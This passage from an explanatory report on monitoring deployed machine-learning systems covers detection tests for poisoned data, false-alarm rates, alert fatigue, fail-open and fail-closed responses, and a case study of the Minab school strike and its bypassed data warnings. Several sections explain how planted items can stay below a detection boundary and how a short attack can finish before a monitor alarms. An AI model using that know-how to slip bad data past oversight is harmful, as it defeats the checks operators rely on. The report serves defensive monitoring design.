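Here *F* is the distribution of normal items and *G* that of the planted ones. Subtracting *F* from both sides gives

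*F*<sub>live</sub> − *F* = ε(*G* − *F*)

Both *F* and *G* lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1. The planted items therefore move the cumulative distribution by at most ε, however extreme their values are.

With 10,000 items and a known reference, the KS threshold is 1.36/√10,000, or 0.0136. Five planted items are a share of 0.0005, so they can move the distribution by less than a twenty-seventh of the threshold. For a shift of 0.0005 to reach the threshold on its own, the team would need

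*n* = (1.36/0.0005)² ≈ 7.4 million items

At the same rate, about 3,700 of those items would be planted. The attack on LAION-400M that replaced 0.00025% of the images is smaller still. A KS test on any one feature would need about 300 billion images to detect it, over 700 times as many as the dataset contains.

Other tests do better if the planted values are extreme. Suppose only one normal reading in a million is above 7.5 metres. Among 10,000 normal readings, the team should expect 0.01 such readings on average, so five would be overwhelming evidence of a problem, even though they barely move the cumulative distribution. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* presents a test based on this idea. The test calculates how often normal data would produce a value at least as extreme as each item's, then checks at many cutoffs whether there are more extreme items than chance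 would produce.

The same work derives a detection boundary, below which planted items are too rare or too similar to normal ones for any test to detect reliably. An attacker can stay below it by choosing ordinary values, such as five false readings of 1.2 metres on a river that is often at that level.

Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, compared testing whole windows of data with scoring single items. The experiments used windows of up to 500 items from seven public datasets, including network traffic, medical images and spacecraft readings. Asadi's method groups normal data into clusters and measures the share of a window's items that fall outside every cluster. When anomalies made up 2% of a window, or 10 items in 500, this share separated contaminated windows from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.86. MMD scored 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and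 the best test that does not model normal data this way scored 0.73.

Counting unusual items has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a change in the mix of normal items. Asadi also built windows entirely from normal items but in changed proportions, as if the flood service received far more dry-day readings than usual. On the three datasets where this comparison was cleanest, the count did no better than chance, while MMD scored at least 0.98. Detecting both kinds of change therefore requires both kinds of test.

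### Detectors that score single inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors score each input as it arrives, so they can raise an alarm before the model uses it. Many rely on the model itself. Some measure the model's uncertainty about its answer, on the assumption that a classifier will be less certain about an unfamiliar image. Others measure how far the model's internal representation of the input is from those of its training examples.

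Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested the uncertainty methods on 14 image models. With each threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detectors also accepted, on average, over 60% of images from outside the training categories.

One reason is that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories. The researchers trained a small model to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537 at recognising the dogs as unfamiliar.

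The opposite error, mistaking familiar data for unfamiliar data, is also common. A photograph with several objects in it can make a model uncertain because more than one label is correct, even if the training data contained many such photographs. Li and colleagues found that the uncertainty methods scored only about 0.6 at telling these images from unfamiliar ones.

Larger models and more training data reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Training a model on examples of unfamiliar images also helped in most tests, as long as later unfamiliar images resembled those examples. But it made one model over 10% less accurate on familiar objects in altered images, because the training had lowered its confidence on anything unusual.

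Detectors that don't depend on a classifier can also raise more false alarms than intended and miss most anomalies. Asadi set a detector's thresholds to flag 1% of normal items. It flagged close to 1% on datasets with few features, but 4.1% on images of handwritten digits with 64 features, where it found only 15% of the anomalies.

An unusual reading can be the most valuable one the flood service receives. If the river reaches 6.8 metres for the first time, a detector will flag the reading as unlike anything in the reference data, even though it is true and the town urgently needs the warning. The false reading replayed from a dry Tuesday would look normal.

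### Changed data and worse decisions

Even when an alarm correctly reports that the data have changed, the model may still work well. What matters is whether the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed too:

| What changes | Example | Tests on the inputs | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A wet autumn brings many high readings | Raise an alarm | May stay the same |
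| The relationship between inputs and outcome | Builders remove part of the flood wall, so the town floods at a lower level | Find nothing | Falls |

Rabanser and colleagues found that statistical tests can correctly detect changes in data that do no harm. They trained a model on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other side. The tests detected a large difference, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. They also flagged a difference between the standard training and test images of the handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right, which was harmless too.

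Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from the live inputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared 10 of them on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They were effective for some changes, such as artificial image corruptions, but not across all the complex changes found in real data.

True outcomes are better evidence, but they arrive late. The flood service can grade a forecast six hours after making it, while a bank may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment. Small declines in accuracy also take more outcomes to detect than large ones. If a model has been right 90% of the time, its score on 100 new cases will usually fall within about 6 percentage points of that, so 75% would be strong evidence of a decline. Detecting a drop to 88% would take many hundreds of cases. Floods are rare, so the service might need years to collect enough of them.

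When people can label past inputs on request, Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the live items that look least like the reference data. If the model is wrong about many of them, the change in the data is probably harmful. In their experiments, they could approximate the model's accuracy by labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the items. This method works for photographs, which a person can label immediately, but not for a forecast of tonight's flooding, which nobody can label until the night is over.

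Even when a monitor can compare predictions with actual outcomes, its alarms can suggest the wrong remedy. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that track a model's errors on artificial data streams. These detectors raised alarms even when only the inputs had changed and the rule linking them to outcomes had not. A team would normally take such an alarm as a reason to retrain the model. A monitor that tracked the inputs and the rule separately identified every change correctly, but took longer to respond. The test used only four simple kinds of stream, so this result may not carry over to messier data.

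*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor for calibration, meaning whether events that a model gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. The monitor is designed to limit false alarms however long it runs. But it can raise an alarm when a model's calibration improves, and it may miss a change that soon reverses. For example, if an attacker falsified the river level for one afternoon, the attack could be over before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm.

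### How many alarms are real

False alarms become a serious problem when bad inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day, of which 10 are bad. A detector catches 99% of the bad inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9  
false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 1% of the alarms are therefore real (9.9/(9.9 + 1,000)). If each alarm takes five minutes to examine, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, which would occupy 10 or 11 people on eight-hour shifts.

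Catching all of the bad inputs would hardly change this result, because it would add only 0.1 true alarms a day. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each affecting 10 records. If a detector flagged 70% of the affected records and 1 in 100,000 of the others, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that even detectors built on fixed rules could achieve both rates. These record and break-in counts are assumptions, but the conclusion holds whenever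 good inputs vastly outnumber bad ones.

A second check can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first detector's. Suppose the system sends all 1,010 alarms to a second check that also catches 99% of bad inputs and wrongly confirms 1% of good ones. About 9.8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so about half are real. But if both checks react to unusually high readings, a record flood will set off a false alarm in both. For the flood service, the bridge camera would be a more useful second check than another statistical test on the same readings.

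The 99% detection rate is also optimistic, because developers measure such rates on faults they already know about.

### How people respond to many alarms

Engineers at Meta silenced data alerts that were wrong too often, and other teams report similar problems. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 machine-learning practitioners, found that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added work and caused alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts because there are so many. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues also link alert fatigue to choices teams make when they first set up monitoring.

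Hospitals have measured this for longer, because prescribing software warns staff about dangerous drug combinations. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which staff overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large medical centre whose new system averaged 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept the system.

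People who override many alerts may still be paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can be a sound clinical decision or a response to a duplicate message. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a careful doctor should override most of them. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing staff to miss the alerts that matter.

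Attention may fall as alerts increase. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift described themselves as less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts and observed them at one point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference. Nurses on busier wards may have received more alerts and also been more tired.

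Complaints are not a reliable measure either. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that poor alerts caused them less fatigue. One explained that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them.

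## What happens after a warning: blocking, fallback, override and responsibility

A runtime check helps only if a failed check changes what happens next. Suppose a reading from gauge 7 fails a check at 2:00 during a storm, while the engineer on call is asleep, and the next forecast runs at 2:05. The flood service needs a rule, written beforehand, for what to do with the reading.

### Responses to a failed check

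The flood team can choose from several responses, and each has a cost:

| Response | In the flood service | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the data | Run the forecast without gauge 7 | A true record level would be lost too |
| Quarantine the data | Hold a suspicious bulletin until a duty officer has read it | The bulletin gets older |
| Use the last good value | Use gauge 7's level from 1:45 again | The river may have risen since |
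| Switch to a simpler model | Warn the town when one trusted gauge passes a fixed level | Less accuracy and shorter notice |
| Ask a person | Phone the duty officer | Delay, and perhaps no better information |
| Continue with a label | Issue the forecast marked "gauge 7 unconfirmed" | People may ignore the label or never see it |

Rejecting a reading is difficult because the forecast model needs twelve levels as input. If the code fills the gap with 0, the model will treat the river as empty at that gauge. In staging, the team can test how well the forecast works on the February flood with gauges missing. There are 12 ways to lose one gauge and 66 ways to lose two, few enough to test them all. But real failures tend to come in groups, and one fallen mobile mast could cut off every gauge in a valley.

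Reusing the last good value is a reasonable stopgap if the value keeps its original event time. If the service stamps the reused level 2:00, and then 2:15, it will never look old. With its true time of 1:45, the level reaches the 25-minute age limit at 2:10, and the service can then switch to the simpler model. Cloudflare's engineers also reused earlier data to end their November 2025 outage, installing a previous version of the feature file by hand about three hours after visitors began to see error pages.

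A simpler model might warn the town whenever the gauge below the dam passes 4 metres. It would miss some floods that the full model predicts, but it depends on one reading instead of twelve. It needs its own tests. If possible, it also needs its own connection to the gauge, because a fallback that gets its data from the authority's server will fail together with the main forecast.

Asking a person works best when that person can check another source of information. A duty officer might be able to look at the bridge camera or call a road crew. An officer who sees only the same twelve readings as the program has no better basis for a decision than the program had.

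Labels are quick but easy to lose. The forecast model takes numbers as input, so a label on gauge 7's level disappears at that step unless the code carries it through to the warning. Even then, residents who receive a text about an unconfirmed gauge may not know whether to leave. A label is more useful to a program or an official with a rule for acting on it, such as that nobody may cancel a warning based on unconfirmed data.

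### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it continues with the data after a failed check, and fails closed if it stops using them. Which does less harm depends on how often the alarm is right and on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the flagged data are bad, *B* the harm from using bad data and *G* the harm from withholding good data. Failing closed does less harm on average when

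*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

In the earlier example of a detector that checks a million inputs a day, about 1% of alarms were real, so there were about 100 false alarms for each real one. Blocking flagged inputs would then be worthwhile only if using a bad input did more than 100 times as much harm as withholding a good one. Suppose a bank loses £500 when it accepts a fraudulent payment, and £3 in staff time and lost goodwill when it blocks a genuine one. The ratio is 167, so the bank should block flagged payments. If blocking a genuine payment cost £10, the ratio would be 50, and the bank should let flagged payments through or pay for a second check.

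The calculation is harder for a flood because the harm from each mistake depends on whether the reading is high or low. If gauge 7 reports 6.8 metres for the first time, wrongly accepting the reading means residents spend a night in a sports hall, while wrongly rejecting it may mean people drown. For a suspicious low reading, wrong acceptance is the more dangerous mistake because it could cancel a needed warning. The team could therefore accept suspicious readings that raise the estimated risk (fail open) and reject those that lower it (fail closed). This would make it harder for an attacker to hide a flood but easier to cause false warnings, and residents may stop responding after several of those.

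Failing closed can also let an attacker shut down the service. If the whole service stops whenever its data look wrong, someone who can send messages as gauge 7 can keep it offline by reporting an obviously false river level, such as 50 metres, every 15 minutes. Blocking only the gauge that failed the check limits the damage.

Stopping the system may not even be safe. Residents can't tell a flood service that has shut down from one that has found no danger, so the service should announce that its forecast is unavailable. Cloudflare's older routing software also failed silently when it gave every request a bot score of zero.

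Failing closed is most justified when the action is irreversible and can wait. A city that gets conflicting records about whether anyone lives in a building can postpone the demolition by a day with little harm.

### How examination makes data older

Quarantine adds directly to the age of the data:

age at use = age on arrival + time in quarantine

The same trade-off applies to retraining. GATE, the system at Meta that Shankar and colleagues described, can block a day's data before a model learns from it, but they noted that blocking too many updates leaves the model stale. If a model retrains every night and the check blocks three nights in a row, the live model misses the last three days of data. That may be acceptable for a model that predicts slow changes in taste, but harmful for one that has to recognise a new kind of spam.

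Holding data longer before it is used usually lets staff find more faults. Carlini and colleagues estimated that Wikipedia's editors would catch 50% of vandalism in five minutes and 90% in a day. Suppose a water authority announces at 5 p.m. that a dam will release water at 8 p.m., and that staff checking the bulletins catch false ones about as fast as Wikipedia's editors catch vandalism. With a five-minute hold, staff would catch half of the false bulletins, and residents would have almost three hours to prepare for a real release. With a 24-hour hold, staff would catch 90%, but a genuine bulletin would reach residents at 5 p.m. the next day, 21 hours after the release.

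If residents need an hour to leave, the service has to pass on the bulletin by 7 p.m., so the team has at most two hours to check it. The team also needs a rule for a bulletin that nobody has finished checking by that time. Since this one warns of danger, the service could send it with a label saying that the check is unfinished.

Waiting times can also grow quickly when many items need examination. Suppose one officer needs five minutes per item on average, and so can handle 12 an hour. Under the same assumptions as the earlier queue of sensor updates, the average time from arrival to decision is

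60 / (12 − *λ*) minutes

where *λ* is the number of flagged items per hour. With 6 items an hour the average is 10 minutes, and with 11 it is an hour. A storm makes this worse from both sides, because unusual readings set off more alarms just when the river is changing fastest.

The service can avoid some of the delay by blocking data for one use while allowing it for another. A resident's report of a flooded street can go to the duty officer at once but be held for a week before the forecast model trains on it.

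### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Anonymous officials told reporters that the US military was attacking a naval base that had once included the school, and that it relied on a target record years out of date. The military's databases reportedly carried warnings that the data were old. If these accounts are right, a runtime check caught the stale data, but the warnings did not stop the strike.

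Some of the evidence is public. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility on the day of the strike. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

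The number of deaths is less certain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. In March, the Associated Press article *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* reported more than 165 deaths. A Bloomberg investigation in September counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The United States has also not formally settled who was responsible. More than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released its investigation's findings. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike.

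The account of what went wrong inside the US military comes almost entirely from unnamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on it said that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Reuters (2026) wrote at the time that it was unclear how the old data came to be used. Later reports offer an explanation:

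| Time | What the site looked like | What reportedly happened to the target data |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base shared a compound | The record described a military site |
| 2016 | A fence stood between them, and the school had its own entrance | The record stayed the same |
| 2019 | The building was a school | An analyst recorded the change in a tool with no link to the target database |
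| December 2025 | Images showed many people playing in the yard | The record stayed the same |
| Early 2026 | | Both target databases carried warnings that data on Iranian targets needed updating; commanders approved the strikes |

The clearest fault in the data path involves the analyst's correction. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the official target database, MIDB, has never been linked to at least two intelligence databases. The military built MIDB in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without updating the record. In a July letter about the strike, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), lawmakers asked whether the military's intelligence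 and targeting databases could exchange data at all.

The second failure came after the warnings. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN's earlier reporting by the state news agency Xinhua, attributes the shortage of time to Pentagon leaders, who kept pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts updated the most urgent targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority targets, including the one in Minab, still had old data when the war began.

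Updating the launcher data first made sense, because launchers can move and could threaten US forces. But that does not explain why fixed sites with unchecked data stayed on the target list for the first day. Buildings stay in place, so failing closed, which here means holding off strikes on those sites until their data had been checked, would mainly have delayed the attackers. Commanders may have had a military reason to hit every target at once, but none of the sources quoted in these reports gives one.

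*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Assuming an analyst needs two hours to recheck one target, rechecking 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 analysts. A careful check could take much longer. But the military had time to prepare, since the administration had spent weeks planning the war, as the senators point out in their letter.

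The warnings were also less informative than the analyst's note. According to CNN's sources, they applied to many Iranian targets and gave the age of the data as the problem. A commander could not tell from them which old records were wrong, and many were probably still accurate, like the survey of the flood wall. The 2019 note identified what had changed at this site, but it never reached the people choosing targets. A warning that the building was now a school would have been much harder to ignore than one covering most of a list, which people can easily dismiss, as hospital staff do with drug alerts.

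Before a strike, US forces can also use target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone started the procedure for this target.

### The disputed role of AI in the strike

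The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, throughout the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. These reports concern the campaign as a whole and do not show that Maven proposed the school as a target.

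*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the opposite view from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the Minab compound probably came from a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could then have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, but nobody has established whether they did. Without that comparison, reviewers with an outdated record would have had little reason to doubt it.

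Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on officials involved in the unreleased review, gives AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation's findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes further than those findings by naming only AI.

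The two views could both be true. People may have written the false record, and a targeting system may have passed it on as designed. Officers may then have relied on the system for work that analysts used to do by hand, including noticing that a record was old. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point than the March report because it came six months later and from people closer to the investigation. But its sources are also anonymous, and the finding of overreliance does not show which check, if any, people left to the software.

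There were fewer staff who might have caught the error by hand. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes earlier US improvements, including the use of several intelligence sources, teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation before each strike that the target was lawful. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to extend this work. In a letter about a May 2026 inspector general's report on the plan, Crow, Warren and other lawmakers accuse the administration of defunding and impeding civilian protection. The inspector general also found that the department had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives, and attributed early delays to slow hiring and a lack of guidance from senior leaders.

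More automation might have helped. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This check would improve on an age warning by using an independent source and identifying a specific contradiction. But it would also raise false alarms, since public maps contain errors and outdated entries, and an enemy could add a false school to protect a base. A commander could also bypass its alerts as easily as the others.

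TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that Palantir was now emphasising civilian protection. For a case like Minab, the useful test of any new feature is whether it can stop a strike on an unverified target or only display another warning.

### What the military did with its findings

A data fault that has caused one accident may cause another until somebody corrects it. US forces normally examine a notable strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its intended target. According to Cohen, they were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to its interviews with the service members involved.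 The sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the DIA and other agencies might have had a role in the error. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the later delay to the number of failures and how many years they went back. Both concerns are reasonable, since an agency should not be the only judge of its own mistake. But the military could have told its targeting staff at once which kinds of record had proved unreliable, while keeping the question of blame confidential. It is not publicly known whether it did so.

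In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. No release is known since then, so the main account of the failure still cannot be compared with the official one.

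### Who is responsible for the checks

For the Minab target, the DIA was in charge of the databases, Central Command turned the data into coordinates, and Palantir supplied software. But under US doctrine, the commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. An article in Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm but lacks the institutional commitment to use them.

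Civilian operators also depend on data that other organisations produce. Official documents give them a good deal of guidance on which risks to consider, but much less on what to do when a check fails.

In May 2025, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners published the most practical of these documents, a guide to securing AI data. It advises organisations to choose reliable sources, record the provenance of their data, verify hashes, authenticate changes with digital signatures, and repeat their risk assessments over time. For the flood service, this would mean recording where each bulletin came from and checking the authority's signature. The guidance has no legal force of its own. The operator has to decide how old a reading may be, which failed checks should block data, and who may overrule a block.

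Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make the model fail. Article 15 doesn't set a maximum age for data or an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also doesn't specify whether a system should fail open or closed, because a single rule would be difficult to apply to both a medical device and a recruitment tool.

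Article 15 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies can find the date that applies to their systems in the amended text. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it offers no protection in a case like Minab.

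Following NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to addressing bypassed warnings, because it calls on organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or switching off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2026 NIST report on monitoring deployed systems, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, describes obstacles such as the lack of ground truth. It can help a team anticipate what will be hard to monitor, but it sets no standard.

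The flood team would have to write rules to fill these gaps. It could require a named officer to give a reason for each override, and limit the override to one gauge or one bulletin for one hour. It could also require a second officer to agree before anyone uses flagged data to cancel a warning. These steps take time, so the team might let one officer send a warning alone. If officers override the same check every week, the team should find out whether the check is too sensitive or the officers are under too much pressure.

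Responsibility is harder to assign across organisations. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A deployer that controls the input data of a high-risk system must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A flood forecast is not clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though a system that decides where to send emergency crews is. Either way, the town using the forecast does not control the gauges, and the water authority that runs them supplies data, not an AI system. The town would need a contract that obliges the authority to announce changes of unit, sign its bulletins, send a heartbeat and correct known errors in every linked database. The contract should also include the phone number of someone at the authority who can confirm a reading at any hour.
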